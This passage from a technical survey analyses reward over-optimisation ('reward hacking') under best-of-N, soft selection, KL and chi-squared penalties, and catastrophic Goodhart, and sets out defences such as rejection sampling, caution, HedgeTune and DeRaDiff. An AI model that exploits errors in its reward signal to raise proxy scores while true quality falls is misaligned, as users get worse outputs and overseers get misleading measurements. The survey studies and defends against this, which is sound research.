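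Best-of-N can do much worse. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average scoring error under a distribution with coverage $C$ is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Best-of-N can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely, so its average error can grow to about $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. For any large enough $N$, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the loss is about that large, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best $N$, the worst-case loss is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the ideal is of order $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the worst-case loss is ten times the ideal, ignoring constants.

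### Selecting answers by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that subtracts a penalty for the largest average error the reward model could be hiding. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the distribution of answers. Subtracting it from the expected score therefore gives a lower bound on true quality, apart from a constant. Up to another constant, $\beta C/2$ is $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the base model, $\tfrac12E_{p_{\text{base}}}[(p/p_{\text{base}}-1)^2]$. The best distribution under this penalty is

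$$p(y)=p_{\text{base}}(y)\,\max\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below $\lambda$ disappear, and the others gain probability in proportion to how far they exceed it.

Suppose the base model gives four equally likely answers, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. At $\beta=0.2$, $\lambda$ is 0.4. The probability of the first two answers falls to zero, the third stays at 1/4, and the fourth rises from 1/4 to 3/4. Best-of-N with many candidates would return the fourth almost every time.

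To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws N answers, sorts their scores and finds the $\lambda$ that makes the average weight 1. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts. No answer can become more than about $R/\beta$ times as likely, where $R$ is the maximum reward, so roughly that many candidates are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The loss relative to the competitor is then at most of order

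$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

At $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, all three terms equal $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, which matches the best possible rate. This guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Accuracy can still fall from an early peak, but not below the guaranteed level. However, the right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers usually don't know.

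The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini. The four reward models are in order of size, from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH contains harder ones, and the MMLU questions cover maths and chemistry.

| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
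| GSM8K, rejection sampling | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, rejection sampling | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, rejection sampling | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, the new method prevented most of the harm on GSM8K and MMLU but barely improved on the base model. With LLAMA-RM, plain best-of-N did just as well on all three tasks. The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ they found but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 candidates, far into the range where over-optimisation occurs. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

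They suggest the gains are modest because best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal in theory when answers are simply right or wrong. The advantage might be larger for tasks that require finer distinctions, such as judging the quality of a proof.

### Caution discounts each answer separately

Yu and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it limits every departure from the base model equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. Their own method, caution, estimates how uncertain the reward model's score is for each answer.

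Caution uses the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its layers computes for an answer. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these features on typical answers sampled from the base model. It should predict them well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones. If $T(y)$ are the real features and $P(y)$ the predicted ones, caution selects the candidate with the highest value of

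$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\|P(y)-T(y)\|^2$$

The idea reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by giving an agent a bonus for poorly predicted situations. Caution needs no human labels beyond those used to train the reward model, and the check takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

For one GSM8K question, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long and methodical, but it contained a mistake and left out the required final line. Applying caution moved it to 996th place. For another question, applying caution raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

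The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate up to 512 answers (N) per question and OASST to score them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training questions, so the other two tests measure how well it transfers. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
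|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised peak accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as rising steadily with N, but their figures include a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

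In the last row, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell to 1.7% as N grew. If the reward model's scores were random, choosing the highest one would be like choosing any answer, and accuracy would have stayed flat. The highest scores must therefore have gone systematically to wrong answers. Subtracting a moderate penalty can't correct such a ranking, and ignoring the reward model worked twice as well as discounting its scores. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model to the penalty raised final accuracy by less than a point.

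Without the reward model, the penalty selects the answer whose features most resemble those of the base model's usual answers to GSM8K. Much of caution's benefit therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers, which would make it closely resemble the defences that stay near the base model. Some of the benefit may come from format, since typical answers end with the required line.

The choice of features also affects accuracy. With 80% of the weight on the penalty, caution's final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0%, compared with 74.9% when the predictor instead learned to imitate a randomly initialised network, the standard approach in exploration research. Larger predictors had roughly half the prediction error of smaller ones, but final accuracy fell from 81.3–82.2% to 78.4–80.2% because the more accurate predictors also reproduced the features of unusual answers.

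Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified case where answers are normally distributed vectors and scores are linear. The reward model scores a few directions correctly but may score the others wrongly. If the irrelevant directions add as much variation to its scores as the relevant ones, best-of-N achieves only 71% of the possible gain, however large N becomes. With a suitable penalty, the loss stays below a fixed limit as N grows, so the share achieved approaches 100%. Best-of-N still improves with N in this model even without the penalty, so the analysis explains how pessimism can recover lost gains but not why accuracy falls in the experiments.

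### The cost to good but unusual answers

Pessimism penalises an unfamiliar answer whether it is overrated or excellent. Suppose an ordinary proof scores 1 with a penalty of 0.1, and an original one scores 2 with a penalty of 1.5. The ordinary proof then wins by 0.9 to 0.5, even if both unpenalised scores are correct. The general argument allows for this, because its bound of $2u(x)$ is weakest when the best output is also the most uncertain. Trabucco and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, too strong a penalty stops the optimiser from leaving the recorded designs at all.

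Yu and colleagues' analysis doesn't account for good answers that are rejected because they are unfamiliar. It assumes that true quality depends only on the directions the reward model has learned, so an answer can't be better for any other reason. Their experiments measure only overall accuracy, which combines the bad answers avoided with the good ones lost. On GSM8K, the most typical of 512 answers was right 80.3% of the time, so preferring typical answers does little harm. On MATH-500 it was right only 11.9% of the time. For the other questions, any correct answer among the candidates was less typical than the one selected by the penalty.

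The harm from a wrong score also depends on whether anyone can still check the output. An unfamiliar output with a high score is a poor choice to deliver to a user but a good one to show a human judge, whose rating would correct the reward model where it is least reliable. DAS and SEIKO added their bonus for uncertain predictions for this reason, in settings where the reward could still be queried. Subtracting a penalty makes more sense once the reward model is final and the selected output goes straight to the user.

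## The case for optimising less

A flawed reward model can still rank most outputs sensibly, so the first few candidates or gradient steps often improve quality even if later ones reduce it. A developer can therefore stop searching before quality starts to fall, rather than change the score, as pessimism does.

Khalaf and colleagues call the stopping point the "hacking threshold". When a method's parameter, such as N in best-of-N, is set above this threshold, true quality falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They call tuning the parameter to the threshold "hedging".

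### When quality has a single peak

Their analysis replaces each proxy reward with its percentile $u$ among the base model's outputs. For best-of-N this loses nothing, because the method uses only the order of the scores. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at percentile $u$, the winner's expected quality is

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,Nu^{N-1}\,du$$

According to one theorem, true quality either moves in one direction as optimisation grows or reverses direction exactly once. The theorem applies when stronger optimisation steadily shifts probability towards higher percentiles, as it does in best-of-N. The only condition on true quality is that it is bounded.

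That claim is too general. Suppose outputs have a quality of 1 below the 50th percentile and between the 90th and 99th, and 0 everywhere else. Expected quality is then $V(N)=0.5^N+0.99^N-0.9^N$, which falls from 0.59 for one candidate to 0.37 for three, rises to 0.71 for 25 and falls again to 0.37 for 100. The proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with the strength of optimisation.

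Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a sounder version for best-of-N: $V$ has no more turning points than $Q$. Their argument starts from the value of one more candidate:

$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

An extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the first N candidates all fall below percentile $u$ and the new one lands above it. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ has at most one peak, and the best N is the first at which another candidate would not help.

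Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by the slope of $Q$ at its two ends. The table assumes that $Q$ turns at most once.

| Regime | $Q$ at the lowest percentiles | $Q$ at the highest percentiles | True quality under stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
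| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Falls from the start |

The slopes are only a rough guide for best-of-N, which can't use fewer than one candidate. A $Q$ that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at the 10th percentile and then falls back to 0 belongs in the second row, but going from one candidate to two lowers expected quality from 0.50 to 0.37.

Steady improvement is one of the four regimes in Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Despite its name, the theorem therefore doesn't imply that every imperfect reward model eventually makes outputs worse.

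### Which errors make quality fall

Whether $Q$ falls at the highest scores depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The reward model scores each answer as its true quality plus an independent random error. A score of 5 then requires an error of 4 for a good answer and 5 for a bad one.

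Suppose half of all answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the reward model's score is quality plus a random error. An answer that scores 5 is then either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as one of 5, so the answer is almost certainly good. Under a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is only 2.2 times as likely, and the answer has a 68% chance of being good. At a score of 20 the chance falls to 55%, because an error of 19 is hardly more likely than one of 20. The highest scores therefore carry almost no information about quality, and as N grows, the average quality of best-of-N answers falls back to that of a random draw.

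Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever true quality is bounded and the errors are independent. They also show that normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random draw if the errors vary most among bad outputs.

Their survey of real reward models found few failures. They examined 13 models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, and checked whether the top eighth of answers by score were better than average. The top answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on MBPP+, a programming test. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on this test peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other models, including one with 340 billion parameters, accuracy was highest with no selection and between 7.6 and 17.1 points lower with 32 candidates.

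A larger search could still expose faults that rarely appear with 32 candidates. If only the top 0.1% of scores are wrong, the search selects a faulty output about 3% of the time with 32 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000. A rising curve is therefore not reliable evidence about searches with more candidates than were tested.

### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and then chooses among them at random, favouring high scores:

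$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i/\gamma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r_j/\gamma}}$$

At a high temperature $\gamma$, the choice is nearly uniform, and at a very low one, the method is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-N. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and $\gamma=1$, the candidates have a 9%, 24% and 67% chance of being chosen. If the third candidate is overrated, the method still picks another one about a third of the time.

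As the number of candidates N grows with the temperature $\gamma$ fixed, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution at that temperature. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a proof that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to that of soft best-of-N shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$. Adding candidates therefore makes the sampling more accurate without indefinitely strengthening the optimisation. But if the temperature is too low, the tilted distribution is itself over-optimised, and adding candidates brings soft best-of-N closer to it.

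Khalaf and colleagues wanted a method with one setting instead of two. Their Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. The chance that every candidate falls below percentile $u$ is $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, where $u$ accounts for the guaranteed candidate and the exponential for the random number of others. Differentiating gives the winner's density:

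$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

If the reward is the percentile $u$, the tilted distribution is proportional to $e^{u/\gamma}$. Best-of-Poisson has the same exponential shape, multiplied by the slowly changing factor $1+\mu u$. When both have the same average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution's.

By the same calculation, ordinary best-of-N is only slightly worse, exceeding the minimum by about 0.02 nats with two to four candidates and by less with many. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that $\mu$ can be any positive number, whereas N must be a whole number. The match also holds only for score percentiles. A tilt based on raw scores can differ considerably if a few outputs score far above the rest.

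### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the setting from a calibration set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. A larger reward model or a language model acting as a judge can supply the true scores. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which the marginal gain in true quality is zero. For best-of-N, the condition is

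$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

The left side is the derivative of $V(N)$. The factor $1+N\log u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/N}$ and positive above it, so a small increase in N moves probability from outputs below that percentile to outputs above it. At the threshold, the two effects on quality cancel.

In one of the paper's examples, quality $Q(u)$ at percentile $u$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which peaks at the 92nd percentile. Expected quality with $N$ candidates, $V(N)$, is then proportional to $N/\big((N+12)(N+13)\big)$, which is largest at $N=\sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5. On a scale where the best output has a quality of 1, expected quality is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

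For soft best-of-N, the best temperature is where the covariance between true quality and percentile averages zero, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. Khalaf and colleagues say that this condition is harder to solve numerically and that their single-peak guarantee doesn't extend to soft best-of-N. Even for best-of-N, a zero derivative can mark a minimum, so a developer should also compare quality at nearby settings.

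Wang and colleagues extend the calibration from one setting to several weights. Their method, SLOP, applies soft selection to a weighted sum of the base model's log-probability and the scores of other models. It adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise true quality on the calibration prompts. SLOP can give a negative weight to a reward model that ranks answers backwards, whereas choosing a smaller N could only limit the damage.

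### Tests of hedging

Khalaf and colleagues first built a proxy reward model with a known fault. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and scored them with an existing reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They made the proxy agree with these scores except among the best 5% to 20% of summaries, where they reversed the order.

True quality rose and then fell as N increased. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N at its best temperature beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% in expected reward, starting at around 50 candidates. Reward here is the probability that the chosen summary's true score is at least 10% higher than that of a random one. This disagreement is milder than many real faults, since even an unlimited search would return a summary near the 95th percentile of true quality.

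The second experiment used proxies that developers might train. Khalaf and colleagues treated the scores of AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as true quality and used them to label pairs of answers. They trained small reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs, and in some runs they first reversed 25% of the labels at random. They then applied each selection method to 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt.

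Over-optimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Where quality rose and then fell, soft best-of-N at a well-chosen temperature reached the same peak as the other two methods and stayed nearly flat as N grew further. Best-of-N at the right N did at least as well with fewer candidates. Some proxies made answers worse from the start, so picking an answer at random was best. In a few runs, quality fell or stagnated before improving at large N, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the gain.

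Gui and colleagues tested stopping by using half of each dataset to decide whether to limit N and by how much, and the other half to measure the result. In the six combinations with faulty top scores, limiting N and soft selection each raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was under one point for either method, because most reward models needed no limit.

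### One setting for many prompts

HedgeTune needs some measure of true quality, and the most useful labels, those for high-scoring answers, are expensive to collect. A large search selects mostly from the top 1% of scores, but only about one in 100 randomly chosen answers to a prompt will be in that range. Developers can get more from their labels by concentrating on high-scoring answers.

The calibrated setting also has to suit every prompt, whereas caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, discounts each answer separately. Suppose an answer's true quality equals the percentile of its score, except that a small share of answers with the highest scores have zero quality. That share is 5% for half of the prompts and 0.1% for the rest. The best N is 4 for the first group and 31 for the second. Using these separate settings gives an average quality of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the best shared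 setting, N = 6. Averaging such groups can also give $Q$ several peaks, and the simple stopping rule then no longer works.

Small changes in how a developer uses a reward model can also move the threshold. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to score the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When they gave the model both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and barely fell afterwards. When they gave it only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256.

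In robotics experiments, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with temperatures. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, they had a robot policy propose 75 short action sequences and chose one using a physics simulator with one of three deliberate errors. Without steering, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time.

| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 |
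|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure in the last column comes from a different temperature, and no single temperature was best throughout. With 600 episodes per setting, the differences between columns could also be due to chance. Even with an accurate simulator, best-of-75 succeeded only 49.8% of the time. This suggests that the scoring rule, which looked just five control steps ahead, was an imperfect proxy.

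### Early stopping for image models

In gradient-based methods, the number of steps corresponds to N. A developer can track a held-out reward during optimisation and keep the image, or the fine-tuned model, from just before that reward starts to fall. This needs no change to the algorithm and saves computation.

The right number of gradient steps varies as much as the right N. Fifty steps suited ReNO's one-step models, but Tang and colleagues' black duck had turned blue after about 20. The theorems about best-of-N don't apply to gradient steps, which can produce outputs that the base model almost never would, so nothing guarantees that quality has a single peak as the number of steps grows.

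Stopping early also can't undo existing damage. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, DDPO and DRaFT had lost much of the base model's variety even at the last checkpoints before over-optimisation. The held-out reward is also imperfect, and using it to pick one of 50 checkpoints mildly optimises for it, so the chosen checkpoint has to be evaluated with a different measure.

### Changing the regularisation with DeRaDiff

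Fine-tuning with a KL penalty raises the same question, since a weak penalty allows reward hacking and a strong one prevents improvement. Developers usually find a good strength by training several models. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead train one model and adjust the effective penalty strength while it generates each image.

The method follows from the tilted distribution. If $p_\gamma$ is a model fine-tuned at strength $\gamma$, and training worked perfectly, then $p_\gamma\propto p_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\gamma}$. Mixing it with the base model gives

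$$p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;p_\gamma^{\,\lambda}\ \propto\ p_{\text{base}}\,e^{\lambda r/\gamma}$$

This is the tilted distribution with regularisation strength $\gamma/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=0$ recovers the base model, $\lambda=1$ recovers the fine-tuned model, and $\lambda=0.5$ doubles the regularisation. The sampler doesn't need to compute the reward, because the reward doesn't appear on the left.

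DeRaDiff applies the mixture to every denoising step. Both models draw the next noisy image from a normal distribution, usually with the same variance, and the mixture is then another normal distribution with that variance and the mean

$$\mu=(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\mu_\gamma$$

Mixing each step separately only approximates the correct mixture of finished images. It also requires running both models at every step.

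Manujith and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL with Diffusion-DPO at six strengths and tested whether DeRaDiff could reproduce the results from a single model. The table shows average PickScores over 500 prompts when DeRaDiff started from the model trained at a strength of 2,000.

| Strength | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained | 0.2273 | 0.2314 | 0.2313 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2308 |
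| DeRaDiff | 0.2243 | 0.2296 | 0.2313 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2305 |

When regularisation is stronger than the original model's, DeRaDiff's error is at most 0.14%. But the models trained at strengths from 1,000 to 10,000 differ by only 0.0006, and DeRaDiff's errors reach half of that. It can therefore identify a promising range of strengths, but not reliably the best one within it.

The approximation is less accurate when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, which weakens the regularisation. In the table, DeRaDiff's estimates wrongly show quality already dropping at 1,000. Across all SDXL starting points, the average PickScore error was about 14 times as large when $\lambda$ was above 1. Manujith and colleagues warn that the mixture's variance may become invalid in this range. But if the two models have equal variances, the mixture's variance is the same at any $\lambda$, so the error more likely arises because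 the formula extrapolates beyond both models' predictions. A developer should therefore start from a model with too little regularisation and use DeRaDiff to add more.

This can also repair a model that has already over-optimised. Manujith and colleagues took three such models and used DeRaDiff to imitate one trained at 2,000, which they considered healthy. They compared the resulting images with the healthy model's using FID, a measure of distance between image features that is lower for more similar sets. FID fell from 73.0 to 50.7 for the worst model, trained at 250, and from 61.6 to 47.1 for the one trained at 500. It barely changed for the mildest case, trained at 750, falling from 50.0 to 48.4.

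Imitating a strength of 2,000 with the model trained at 250 requires $\lambda=0.125$, so the base model contributes seven eighths of each step's mean. The comparison doesn't include the base model alone, so it doesn't show how much of the fine-tuning's benefit remains.

Each SDXL training run took about 336 GPU-hours, and replacing ten runs with one cuts computation by 90%. But developers still have to choose $\lambda$. Manujith and colleagues propose an automatic search for the value that scores highest on a reward such as PickScore. If the same reward guided the fine-tuning, this search could favour the most over-optimised setting, so developers need human judgements or a held-out reward to make the choice.

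## Does staying close to the base model protect true quality?

DeRaDiff allows the strength of a KL penalty to be changed with little computation, but no strength will work well if distance from the base model is a poor guide to quality. The argument for the penalty is that a reward model is most reliable on outputs the base model often produces, so a steered model that stays close to the base model can't exploit many of the reward model's errors. Critics reply that a few very large errors may be enough to cause over-optimisation, and that the penalty also discourages outputs that are unusual because they are better.

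### When errors have a limit

Suppose the proxy reward $\hat r$ minus true quality $r$ always lies within a range of width $w$. Steering can then raise the average error by at most $w$ times the share of probability that moves. Pinsker's inequality limits this share to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so

$$E_p[r]-E_{\text{base}}[r]\ \ge\ E_p[\hat r]-E_{\text{base}}[\hat r]-w\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

With $w=1$ and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, at most 10% of the probability mass moves. If the proxy reward rises by 0.3, true quality rises by at least 0.2.

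A KL limit also restricts how often the worst hacks appear. If badly overrated outputs make up 1% of what the base model produces, steering can raise their share to at most 2.7% under a limit of 0.01 nats, 8% under 0.1 nats and 36% under 1 nat.

The inequality can also be adapted to errors that have no strict limit. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, Mroueh's ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ replaces the last term. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove a general version for light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially as their size grows. As the KL divergence shrinks to zero, the most that steering can add to the average error also shrinks to zero.

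The protection weakens quickly at low temperatures. The tilted distribution at temperature $\gamma$ raises the proxy reward by at least $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$, since otherwise the base model would achieve a better objective. Together with the inequality, this means true quality can fall by at most $w^2/(8\gamma)$. For $w=1$, this bound is 0.125 at $\gamma=1$ and 1.25 at $\gamma=0.1$. The second value is uninformative, because errors within a range of 1 can't cause a loss above 1. DAS used a temperature of 0.01 for the Aesthetic Score, so this argument can't explain its good results.

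### Catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some steered model can reach any average proxy reward within any KL budget, however small. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy, true quality need not improve. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

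If a steered model copies the base model except that, with probability $e$, it produces an output to which the base model gives probability $q$, and $e$ is small but much larger than $q$, the KL divergence is about $e\log(e/q)$. The base model might, for example, have probability $1/t^3$ of producing an output that the proxy overrates by $t$ points. To raise the average proxy reward by 10, the steered model has to produce that output with probability $10/t$.

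| Overrated by | Base probability | Steered probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The gain in proxy reward is the same in every row, while the KL divergence from the base model falls towards zero. In the last row, 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs are the base model's usual ones, so true quality barely changes. If the errors were normally distributed, the divergence under the same strategy would instead grow with $t$, at roughly $5t$ nats.

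In theory, a stronger penalty doesn't help when rewards are unbounded and heavy-tailed, because the average of $e^{\hat r/\gamma}$ is infinite at every temperature $\gamma$, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist. The effect in training is less clear. Kwa and colleagues expect that the reward and the KL divergence would usually both grow, which could still improve true quality. But they think quality would probably stay near the base model's if developers cap the KL divergence.

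Clipping the scores to a fixed range removes the problem, but it can hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose clipped reward would not reflect huge gains and losses.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open language reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but a language model would hardly ever write such text.

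Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the study also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's answers, and had a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only 0.019. The same divergence would allow sampling only from the best-scoring one in 630,000 of the chat model's usual answers. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but it found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart.

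Light tails don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues had already measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model accurately scores outputs whose quality is more than 1 from the mean, and adds normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 to all other scores. Nearly all the highest scores go to outputs within 1 of the mean. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the top-scoring outputs approaches 0 as the score threshold rises, but the correct limit is 1, because better outputs within this group still tend to score higher. Either way, quality stops improving, whereas accurate scores would keep raising it.

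### KL penalties and budgets in language models

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of reinforcement learning runs, using a language model and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the run without one, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would.

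The extra proxy reward was therefore all error. A KL penalty encourages a model to gain as much proxy reward as possible per nat of divergence from the base model, and exploiting an error can require no more divergence than a real improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also noticed that their algorithm's built-in limit, which keeps each update close to a recent version of the model, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

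A later experiment also suggests that the path training takes affects true quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed KL penalty of strength 0.06 with one of strength 0.3 that periodically replaces the base model with the current model as its reference. Five successive tilts at 0.3 produce the same distribution as one tilt at 0.06, so the two methods should give the same result. Their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with the resets.

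Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven KL strengths each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones.

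Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. With loose KL constraints, models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

A moderate KL budget clearly helps in these results, but a small budget, which keeps the model close to the base model, can make some shallow errors more prominent. Rafailov and colleagues found that under tighter budgets, an answer's length better predicted the change in its probability during training. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the base model, relies on simple features such as length.

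### Penalising large ratios with chi-squared

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $p/p_{\text{base}}$ over the steered model's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, taken here without the earlier factor of one half, averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Doubling the probability of a common output from 10% to 20% gives a KL of 0.044 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.11. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 1% gives a KL of 0.082 nats, less than twice as large, but a chi-squared divergence of 100, 900 times as large.

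A chi-squared penalty blocks the strategy in the catastrophic Goodhart example. The penalty is about $e^2/q$, which rises from 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last. It fails only when the errors have even heavier tails, with infinite variance.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy reward and true quality on the base model's outputs, and let $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ be the gains in each, measured in standard deviations. Then

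$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\Big(\hat\Delta-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The standardised proxy reward is $\rho$ times standardised quality plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with quality and has variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, steering can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

For best-of-N with continuous scores, the chi-squared divergence is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, which grows roughly like $N/2$, while KL grows only like $\log N$. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and $\rho=0.8$, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations with four candidates and 0.19 with 16, but no gain with 32.

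In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best strength, the score was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This is strong evidence that staying close to the base model can prevent a collapse in true reward. It is only weak evidence that chi-squared works better than KL, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

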